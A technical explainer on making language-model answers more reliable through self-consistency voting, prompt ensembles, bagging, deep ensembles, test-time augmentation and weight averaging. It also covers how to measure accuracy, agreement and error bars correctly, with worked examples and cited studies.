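# Ensembling, self-consistency voting and consistency training for reliable model outputs

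## Reliable answers, and how to find out why a system's answers vary

Ensembling, self-consistency voting and consistency training are methods for getting more consistent answers from language models. A model can answer the same question differently when someone asks it again, rewords it or includes a hint. Ensembling and self-consistency voting use extra computation to collect several answers to each question and return the most common one. Consistency training trains the model to give the same answer when the question is reworded or accompanied by an irrelevant hint. Which method helps depends on why the answers vary, which you can find out by testing the system on questions whose answers you already know.

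### Where the variation comes from

A model reads a text, the *prompt*, and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred draws, and an early draw can change everything after it. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over answers, and each reply is one sample from it.

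*Temperature* controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. The model computes a score z for each candidate token, and the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. A higher T makes them more even, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token.

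Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) mostly hides variation instead of removing its cause. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, greedy decoding is always right when the right token has probability 55% and always wrong when it has probability 45%. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in an evaluation. In his example, the questions' chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Results can also still vary at temperature 0. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracies with a standard deviation of up to nine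 percentage points at that setting.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Voting methods usually ignore this reasoning and compare the final answers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its probabilities for every later prompt.

### Accuracy and agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers to one question that match the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. A *majority vote* returns the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. The accuracy of the most common answer is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. The *spread across wordings* is the accuracy under the best wording of a question minus the accuracy under the worst.

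A model that gives the same wrong answer forty times out of forty has perfect agreement and zero accuracy. Liu (2026) writes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that "consistency is not correctness". Agreement is a tempting measure because anybody can compute it without an answer key.

Repeated sampling and voting can outvote a model's *random errors*, which vary from sample to sample, but voting confirms its *systematic errors*, which it makes on most samples of a question. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability q. A majority vote of three is then right with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 84% for q = 0.75 and 16% for q = 0.25. As more votes are added, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

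### Tabulating repeated answers

The first step in making a system reliable is to tabulate its answers to questions whose correct answers are known. This involves writing each question in several wordings, drawing several samples per wording at the temperature you plan to use in practice, and recording every answer. The example table below covers three invented questions, with five wordings each and eight samples per wording. Each cell shows the number of correct samples out of eight.

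| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 54 out of 120, or 45%, and on its own that number would tell you nothing about what to do.

The errors on question A are random. A quarter of its samples are wrong however it is worded, so the remedy is to vote over more samples rather than reword it. If each sample has a 75% chance of being right, a vote of five is right about 90% of the time and a vote of nine about 95%, even in the worst case, where all the wrong samples give the same answer.

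Question B has no random error. Anyone who used only wording 4 would see eight identical answers and would learn nothing by drawing eight hundred more. The error is systematic within that wording but varies across wordings, so taking one sample from each of the five wordings gives the right answer by three votes to two. That margin is thin, and it depends on the five wordings somebody wrote. If three in five of all reasonable wordings produce the right answer, a majority vote over five new wordings will be right only about 68% of the time.

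The system gives the same wrong answer to Question C in every sample and under every wording, so no vote over them can correct it. Because Question C also has the highest agreement in the table, a team that judged quality by agreement would rank it first.

Scoring each sample 1 if right and 0 if wrong lets us measure each source of variation. The total variance of the scores is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which splits exactly into 0.0625 from resampling within a wording (all from A), 0.080 from differences between wordings (all from B), and 0.105 from differences between the questions. Averaging over more samples reduces the effect of the first component, and averaging over more wordings reduces the effect of the second. Repetition does not average away the third, because it comes from differences in the model's average success from one question to the next.

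The table needs several samples per wording because a single sample cannot separate variation due to sampling from variation due to wording. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to sampling alone, which could be mistaken for a prompt effect if each prompt is sampled only once. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that requires fewer outputs than a full table. It measures sampling with ten random seeds on one fixed wording, then measures wording separately with thirty variants at temperature 0. However, when the model's probability of giving an answer is near 50%, a trivial change in wording can flip the answer at temperature 0 and look like a large wording effect.

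In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters by altering the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, while the worst word-level change (typos, split words, stray spaces) lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5 in its minimal-reasoning mode, the drops were 5.7 and 9.3 points. They estimate that such changes account for over a quarter of the variance in correctness for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Each condition ran once, so these shares include sampling noise, and Romanou and colleagues call them an upper bound.

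Messing reports a much smaller effect of wording on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Messing's figure is a share of the error in a benchmark average, under wordings that don't change the task or the answer format. The *Brittlebench* share concerns single answers and includes the effects of typos and stray characters. A system that receives clean text from other software is closer to Messing's case, while one that receives text from people typing hurriedly on phones is closer to *Brittlebench*.

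### Help and harm

Suppose you now add a vote and accuracy rises by 1.5 points. That figure is the difference between two others. The *help rate* is the share of questions on which the method turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the *harm rate* is the share on which it spoils a right answer:

accuracy after = accuracy before + help rate − harm rate

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured how often voting helps and how often it harms in very small models, comparing one greedy answer with a vote over five samples on 200 problems per test. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, the vote raised accuracy by 1.5 points on both GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition problems). It helped on 12% of GSM8K problems and harmed on 10.5%, compared with 6% and 4.5% on MATH-500, so it changed more than twice as many results on GSM8K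 for the same net gain. When the model's weights were compressed to four bits, the vote helped on 4% of MATH-500 problems and harmed on 7%, leaving accuracy three points lower than with the single greedy answer.

Always picking the better of the two answers would beat the vote by exactly the harm rate. Of the spoiled answers, 80 to 90% came from votes where the winner held at most two of the five samples, which is reason enough to log the margin of each vote. In 42 to 67% of the spoiled cases, the right answer was among the samples but lost the vote.

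These results come from models with a billion parameters or fewer, with one run per setting, and the rates may not hold for larger models. Some of the harm is also due to chance. Greedy decoding gets Question A right if the right answer's next token is the most likely one at every step, but a vote of five samples still gets it wrong in roughly one run in ten. A harm rate from a single run counts these chance errors together with questions that the vote gets wrong nearly every time. A second run with new samples separates the two.

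### Traps in the measurement

Before voting, software has to extract an answer from each reply, and this step can affect the result more than the choice of method does. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) used stored outputs to recompute nine-output votes under different extraction rules. For a small mathematics model, a rule that read only the last boxed expression left 36.5% of outputs with no usable answer, and voting accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.4%. Software can either exclude unusable outputs from the vote or count them all as the same wrong answer, which can win if there are enough of them. On one task with the older model Vicuna-13B, that choice alone lowered voting accuracy from 68.3% to 19.2%.

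Failures to answer also distort agreement. If a model refuses nine times out of ten, agreement looks perfect because only one answer is left. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* treats the spread as undefined, not zero, when there are fewer than two valid responses. Correct answers can also be counted separately because they are written differently. On one problem in Gui and colleagues' data, four outputs gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the parser counted these as different answers.

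The rule for breaking ties needs to be fixed in advance. Five samples can split two, two and one, for example. Gui and colleagues break such ties at random, while Yang and colleagues choose the answer the model gave a higher probability. Counting a tie as a failure lowers the score and measures a different quantity. Liu proves that with two possible answers and random tie-breaking, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer, so four calls are no more accurate than three.

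The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is part of its wording. Messing cites Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), who found that small changes to the order of the choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard. It therefore helps to shuffle the options between samples and count votes by the content of the chosen option. If votes are counted by letter, a model that always picks the second option, regardless of its content, will look consistent.

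The costliest mistake is probably in the error bars. A hundred and twenty samples from three questions are still three questions. Imagine the table scaled up to 300 questions, a hundred each of types A, B and C, with forty samples apiece. If you treat the 12,000 samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval on the accuracy of 45% is about ±0.9 points. The correct procedure, which Miller sets out, averages the samples of each question first and then computes the standard error from the spread of those 300 averages:

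standard error = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here sᵢ is the average score on question i, s̄ is the average of those scores, and n is the number of questions. The interval becomes ±3.7 points, four times as wide. A two-point gain from a change of method would look decisive under the first calculation but unproven under the second.

Rewordings of one question are no more independent than repeated samples of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. It redraws the list of questions at random many times, keeping all of each question's wordings and samples together, and measures how much the result changes.

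Taking more samples per question therefore soon stops making the measurement much more precise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, going from one sample per question to four halves the variance of the measured accuracy, and no number of samples can remove more than two thirds of it. The remaining variance comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and calls the variation between repeated answers to the same question prediction noise. For a single system, only adding questions reduces data noise. When comparing a system before and after a change, much of the data noise cancels if both versions answer the same questions and the comparison uses the difference on each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models must differ by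 about 11 points to count as different if only their totals are compared, but 2 to 4 points are enough with question-by-question differences and averaged samples.

### Estimating from few samples or incomplete logs

Two samples per question can show whether voting is worth trying. For decisions between two labels, Liu shows that a vote of three raises or lowers accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls on the same question disagree. On a question with success probability q, the vote changes accuracy by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is at most q(1 − q) in size, and two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). In one of Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 gave two different answers on about 0.6% of questions. Allowing for sampling error, this was enough to show, without running any votes, that a vote of three would gain less than half a percentage point.

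A matching test can show that voting helps. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong, a vote of three must improve accuracy, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. Both tests assume that the calls are independent given the question, which may not be true if calls are cached or otherwise linked.

Earlier evaluations have often already generated the samples, but their logs record only whether each answer was right or wrong. That is enough to calculate accuracy but not to predict the result of a vote, which also depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. Gui and colleagues give the example of drawing nine answers at random from 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, and taking a vote. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes, and the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If the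 12 are all different, the correct answer needs only two votes to win, and the vote is right 97.8% of the time.

Such a log can only be used to compute an interval for the vote's accuracy. The lower end assumes that all the wrong answers coincide, and the upper end assumes that they scatter as widely as possible. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge with up to ten options per question, the interval for a vote of nine was between 16 and 33 points wide, depending on the model. Counting the unusable outputs, which cast no vote, narrowed it to between 11 and 21 points. Taking into account the number of options, which limits how widely wrong answers can scatter, narrowed it to between 8 and 14. If there are only two options and the number of unusable outputs is known, the interval becomes a single value, because all the wrong answers must coincide.

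It is harder to tell from the log whether more votes would help. For the step from 9 votes to 17, the interval for the average gain included zero in all four SuperGPQA collections and in 13 of 14 others. If the log holds a count of each distinct answer, this uncertainty goes away, because Gui and colleagues compute the exact average result over every possible subset of the stored answers, usually faster than estimating it by random draws. Evaluations should therefore store the extracted answer for every sample, along with the raw text, the wording, the option order and the settings, which takes little effort. The exact average still describes only the stored answers, and it predicts new ones to the extent that the prompt and settings stay the same and the samples were independent.

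### Vote, correct or train

Once you have the table, you can choose among voting, a calibration correction and training. Voting combines the answers from an *ensemble* of samples, prompts or models into one answer. For question A, that means *self-consistency*, where you sample several chains of thought from one prompt and take the majority vote over their final answers. For question B, it means a *prompt ensemble*, which words the question in several ways. A *calibration correction* adjusts the model's label probabilities to remove a preference that the prompt induces, and it can fix a question like C if that preference causes the error. Training requires extra computation once, during fine-tuning, instead of on every question. *Consistency training* fine-tunes a model to respond alike to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter, and a related method fine-tunes it on *pseudo-labels*,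 here its own majority answers in place of verified ones. If the model never produces the right answer, neither kind of training supplies it, and pseudo-labels would reinforce the mistake in question C. You then need an outside source, such as a verified label, a calculation, or another model that makes different mistakes.

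## Bagging, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation

Researchers worked out most of the theory of ensembles before language models existed. They got several predictions for one input by training the same kind of model on different samples of the data (*bagging*), training one neural network several times from different random starts (a *deep ensemble*), or running one trained model on several altered copies of the input (*test-time augmentation*). They then averaged the predictions or took a majority vote. Combining predictions helps more when their errors are more independent, and the same is true of answers from language models.

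### Bagging

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) proposed bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". You draw N examples at random with replacement from a training set of N, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. You train a model on that resampled set and repeat the process, typically 25 to 50 times. For a new case, you average the models' predictions if they are numbers and take a majority vote if they are labels.

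Breiman's main experiments used decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to its measurements. Trees are unstable because changing a few training examples can change a test near the top, and with it everything below. On a simulated problem where no method can get below 14% error, a single tree was wrong 29.1% of the time and fifty bagged trees 19.3%. Across eleven classification data sets, bagging cut the error rate by 6% to 77%. The 77% cut was small in absolute terms, from about nine errors to two in 14,500 test cases. The 6% cut came from a diabetes data set where a single tree's 25.3% error was already close to the 22.3% achieved by the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison.

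Bagging does not improve a stable method. Breiman also bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the label of the most similar training example, and the error rate was the same with and without bagging on all six data sets. Each training example appears in about 63% of the resampled sets, so a case's nearest neighbour is nearly always in most of them and its label wins the vote.

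Voting can also make a poor classifier worse. Suppose cases with certain measurements belong to class 1 90% of the time, and a tree trained on resampled data predicts class 1 for them 60% of the time. One tree is right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), while a vote over many trees always returns class 1 and is right 90% of the time. If the trees predict class 1 only 40% of the time, one tree is right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%.

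On the simulated problem, most of the gain came from the first 25 resampled sets. The error was 21.8% with 10 sets, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100.

### Why extra members soon stop helping

The variance of an average explains this levelling off. Take n predictions, each with variance v, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of size v, one for each prediction, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

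(nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes but the first stays at rv. Since n independent predictions would have an average with variance v/n, the correlated ones are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent predictions. With r = 0.3, forty predictions are worth 40/12.7, or about 3.1, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, or about 3.3.

| Correlation r | 5 predictions | 10 predictions | 40 predictions | Upper limit |
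|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Averaging five predictions with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 reduces variance more than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.3. Once an ensemble has five or ten members, making them less alike usually helps more than adding others.

Predictions are correlated when they share something, such as training data, a prompt or the difficulty of the question. In the table of invented questions A, B and C, differences between questions and between wordings make up 0.185 of the total variance of 0.2475. Two samples taken under the same wording share both the question and the wording, so their scores have a correlation of 0.75, and averaging any number of them is equivalent to averaging at most 1.3 independent scores. Samples taken under different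 wordings share only the question, so their correlation falls to 0.42 and the limit rises to 2.4.

These figures are only a guide to majority votes, because a vote counts labels instead of averaging numbers. The formula also leaves out systematic error, which averaging can't remove.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) reduced the correlation between trees directly. At every split, each tree can use only a random subset of the measurements, so the trees don't all start with the same split. The forest's error depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them, so making the trees differ helps only while they stay accurate enough.

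Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, expressed this trade-off as an exact identity, now known as the *ambiguity decomposition*. For squared error on any input,

ensemble error = average member error − member spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. To derive it, write each member's error as its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. When you square this and average over the members, the cross term disappears, because distances from a mean add up to zero.

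Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 12 and 13. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, which average 5.67. The ensemble predicts their mean, 11, so its squared error is 1, which equals the average error minus the variance of the predictions, 4.67. The ensemble's squared error can never exceed its members' average, but it can exceed that of the best member. For example, predictions of 10 and 16 average to 13, which is less accurate than the first prediction alone.

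You can measure the spread without knowing any correct answers. Since the ensemble's error can't be negative, the average member error is always at least as large as the spread, so strong disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the members are right, as with question C. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training data. They generated 800 random inputs, found the one on which five networks disagreed most, and added it to the training set with its correct value. On a simple test function, this gave lower error than adding inputs at random.

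### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) turned ensembling into a standard recipe for neural networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. You train the same network several times on the full training set, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. To classify a new input, you average the probabilities the networks give to each label. They recommend using five networks by default.

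Deep ensembles omit Breiman's resampling because it made results worse. A network trained on a resampled set sees only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks benefit from more data. The members already differ without resampling because training from different random initial weights leads to different solutions.

On ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories of photographs, the error was 22.2% with one network, 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. A curve of the form a + b/n, fitted to the figures for one and ten networks, passes within a quarter of a point of those in between. The variance formula has the same form, although it applies to squared error and these figures are shares of wrong labels. The curve levels off at about 18.3% as more networks are added, so five networks achieve roughly four fifths of the improvement possible with this ensemble.

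Averaging also makes the probabilities more trustworthy. A single network often gives 99% to a wrong label. When several networks assign high probability to different labels, averaging spreads the probability across those labels, and the system can pass the case to a person.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this still works when the inputs stop resembling the training data. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with sixteen types of distortion, including blur, at five intensities each. The methods they compared included ensembles of ten networks, dropout and temperature scaling. Dropout averages several runs of one network with random parts switched off. Temperature scaling uses held-out data to pick the temperature T so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. They measured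 accuracy and the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling kept the gap small on clean and mildly distorted images but lost its advantage at stronger levels, because the T that suits clean images does not suit blurred ones. Ensembles had the highest accuracy under distortion and the smallest gap at the stronger levels. They also did best on news articles from unfamiliar topics and on most levels of scrambling in advertising data, though not on handwritten digits. Five members gave most of the benefit, and going up to fifty helped a little more.

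Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble's advantage might come from size alone, since an ensemble of ten has ten times the parameters of one network. Doubling the number of filters in the single network did not improve its accuracy or confidence at medium to high distortion.

### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four image networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same average error, and found that the two mostly fixed the same mistakes. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one of the small networks. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as the correlation between two equally good ensembles.

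They also tested whether an ensemble's accuracy holds up better than a single network's when the data change. Among single networks, accuracy on changed images rises almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary ones. Using 137 existing models for one data set and 78 for another, they found that ensembles follow the same line, even when their members have different architectures. An ensemble's improvement on changed images is therefore what you'd expect from a single network that is equally accurate on ordinary ones.

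This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' test, where doubling the filters, which is one way to enlarge a network, didn't help. Abe and colleagues started from a larger network that already matched the ensemble. They concede that training such a network isn't always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. However, they warn against using disagreement between members as a standalone measure of uncertainty. Disagreement is higher on changed images than on ordinary ones, but it is nearly the same for both when the individual networks are equally unsure about the images being compared.

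Theory partly supports the objection. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied *random feature* models, which compute a fixed random set of features from the input and learn only how to weight them. They proved that when these models have more than enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. Making large networks differ also seems to help little. In experiments on image networks, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that when ensemble members could fit their training data perfectly, the members of better ensembles disagreed less.

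The strongest opposing evidence comes from language models, in a study that wasn't designed to answer Abe and colleagues. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the most from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens and measured the loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually follow. With careful tuning, larger single models kept improving, but the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as model size grows. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models level off at 3.34, and an ensemble of three already beats the single-model limit.

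Their proposed explanation, taken from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), is that one network tends to learn only some of the useful features in its data, while networks with different random starts learn different ones. If that's right, Dern and colleagues' proof may not carry over, because random feature models don't learn their features.

Kim and colleagues also found that the best settings for a single model are not the best for a large ensemble. Letting each member overfit somewhat more, with more passes over the data and weaker regularisation (the penalty that discourages overfitting), lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. This is consistent with the ambiguity decomposition, in which slightly worse members can make a better ensemble if their spread grows by more than their error, although the decomposition is for squared error and Kim and colleagues used a different loss.

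How much this matters for today's largest models is uncertain. Both limits are extrapolated from models that are tiny by current standards, and the limit for single models is based on only four sizes. The comparison also assumes that text is scarce and computation is unlimited. When computation is the constraint, a larger model may be the better choice. A team that only calls models through an API can test whether one call to a larger model beats several calls to a smaller one.

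### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation needs only one trained model. You alter an input in several ways that shouldn't change the right answer, run the model on each version, and average the results. For a photograph, the versions might be mirror images, crops and slight enlargements. A prompt ensemble applies the same principle to variations of a prompt.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, studied a standard set of 30 copies of each image, made by taking five crops at three scales from the original and its mirror image. Averaging over the copies raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 75.8% to 76.9%, and that of the smaller ResNet-18 from 69.4% to 71.0%. But a little over a third of the predicted labels that averaging changed for ResNet-18 were wrong after the change.

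In test-time augmentation, crops and enlargements give more weight to small or off-centre objects, so a model may classify a picture labelled "palace" as "dome", or a plate holding guacamole as "guacamole". Whether such a change is a correction or a mistake depends on which object the labeller had in mind. An alteration that is harmless for one class can also remove the evidence for another. On a data set of flowers, test-time augmentation helped roses most, because a crop still shows the texture of the petals, and did most harm to bougainvilleas, which are recognisable by a small white stamen that some crops cut off.

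They use labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each alteration. On the flowers, learned weights raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small classifier, from 90.3% to 92.6%, while the simple average reached only 90.5%. On ImageNet, the weights for the copies enlarged by 10% fell to zero, but accuracy was about the same as with a simple average (76.8% against 76.9% for ResNet-50). Learned weights therefore seem most useful when there are few classes and enough labelled examples of each. They can also reduce computation, since you don't need to run copies whose weight is zero. With a larger set of 128 alterations, ResNet-50 needed only 37 on ImageNet.

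Sometimes the average is worse than the original prediction. With the set of 128, simple averaging lowered a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, from 74.4% to 73.4%. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports consistent and often large losses across three medical image benchmarks and four network architectures, even though the alterations were ordinary flips, mild rotations and modest colour changes. The losses grew steadily as the number of copies rose from 1 to 100.

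The explanation offered there is that the altered images differ from the training data in a way that disrupts *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales a network's internal values using statistics gathered during training. This pushes the network towards the same wrong answers on many of the altered images, so averaging over more of them does not remove the error. Each alteration or rewording should therefore be tested separately on labelled examples before use, and those clearly less accurate than the original should be dropped.

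### Avoiding the cost of running every member

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as the practical standard for estimating uncertainty, but these requirements rule them out for many uses. One workaround is distillation, which trains a single network to imitate the ensemble.

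Another approach is to share most of the parameters. *BatchEnsemble* gives all the members one common weight matrix per layer and adjusts it for each member with two short lists of numbers. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, four separate networks need four million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000. But the members hardly differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the method performed almost the same as a single network in accuracy, in how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the variance formula, r is close to 1, so the extra members add almost nothing.

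*Weight averaging* combines the models before anyone runs them. You fine-tune one pre-trained model several times, with different settings or data orders, then average the networks weight by weight into a single network, often called a *model soup*. You still pay for every fine-tuning run, but answering a question takes no more compute than with one model.

In a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, averaging the members' weights gives exactly the same result as averaging their predictions. In a neural network, the two results are approximately equal if the members' weights are close together. Each member's output is then nearly the averaged network's output plus a term linear in the difference between their weights. These terms cancel in the average, so the two results differ only by an amount on the order of the squared distance between the members' weights and the averaged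 weights.

For networks with different random starts, the approximation can fail completely. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two units, one active when x is positive and the other when x is negative. A second network can do the same with the units in the opposite order. Both are correct for every x, but averaging their weights combines +1 with −1 at each unit, giving 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Starting every run from the same pre-trained model usually keeps matching units in the same positions.

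Even then, a soup can be worse than the best model in it, so it needs testing on held-out examples. A common procedure starts with the most accurate model, tries adding the others one at a time, and keeps each only if held-out accuracy doesn't fall. Weight averaging also requires access to the weights, so it can't be used on models available only through an API. A soup gives only one prediction, so a system that uses disagreement between members to decide which cases to send to a person needs another signal.

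## Sampling one prompt many times and taking the majority answer

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought from one language model using the same prompt, then takes the majority answer. This creates an ensemble without training extra networks or altering the input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected correct chains of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, even when the correct chains take different routes.

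One of their examples is a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

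### The procedure

1. Write a prompt that asks for reasoning and then a final answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 25".
2. Send the same prompt N times at a temperature above 0.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply and write equivalent answers the same way.
4. Count the answers and return the most common one.
5. If there is a tie, apply a rule chosen in advance.

The reasoning in step 1 lets the samples differ. When Wang and colleagues had LaMDA-137B, another Google model, reason in bare equations, a vote over 40 samples raised its accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.6 points when it reasoned in words. Voting also helped when the worked examples in the prompt contained errors. Swapping random numbers into the examples' reasoning lowered greedy accuracy from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting still raised it to 23.4%.

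The temperature in step 2 has to be high enough for the samples to differ and low enough for most of them to make sense. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the others, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical. Near 0, the samples mostly repeat each other, so the vote returns the same answer as a single call would. At very high temperatures, more chains go wrong, and the right answer can fail to get the most votes.

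Sampling can lower accuracy even at a moderate temperature. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, a single sampled chain from UL2-20B was right 19.7% of the time, compared with 23.6% for greedy decoding. A vote of five reached 24.9%, so most of the improvement over one sample only made up for the accuracy lost by sampling. A fair test of voting therefore compares it with greedy decoding as well as with a single sample.

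The N calls also have to be separate and uncached. Asking for five solutions in a single reply is not a substitute, because the first solution is in the model's context when it generates the second.

For step 3, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". That rule would extract 3 from "The answer is 3 boxes of 12, or 36", so it helps to compare a few dozen replies with their extracted answers. A limit on reply length can also remove the votes of the longest chains, which are probably more common on hard questions.

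In step 4, a plain count did as well as any of the weighted votes that Wang and colleagues tried. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with a plain count. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole reply lowered this to 59.9%. A long reply's probability is a product of many numbers below 1, so one short reply can outweigh several long ones. Correcting for length brought the score back to 74.1%, but the corrected weights were so nearly equal that the vote was almost a plain count. Weighting helped little because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

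Yang and colleagues break ties by summed log-probability, which tends to favour short replies. A random choice between the tied answers does not have this bias. With only two possible answers, an odd N prevents ties.

### What a vote does to one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. Each call starts from the same prompt with fresh randomness, so the samples for that question are independent. For odd N, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

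accuracy = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N samples are right. The last column of the table is for a set of questions, half with p = 0.70 and half with p = 0.40.

| Votes | p = 0.70 | p = 0.40 | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 | 0.577 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 | 0.584 |
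| 21 | 0.974 | 0.174 | 0.574 |
| 41 | 0.996 | 0.097 | 0.546 |

With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how widely the wrong ones are spread. In Gui and colleagues' example, samples are right 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread over twelve wrong answers at 5% each. A vote of five samples is then right about 65% of the time and a vote of eleven about 87%, and accuracy approaches 100% as more samples are added.

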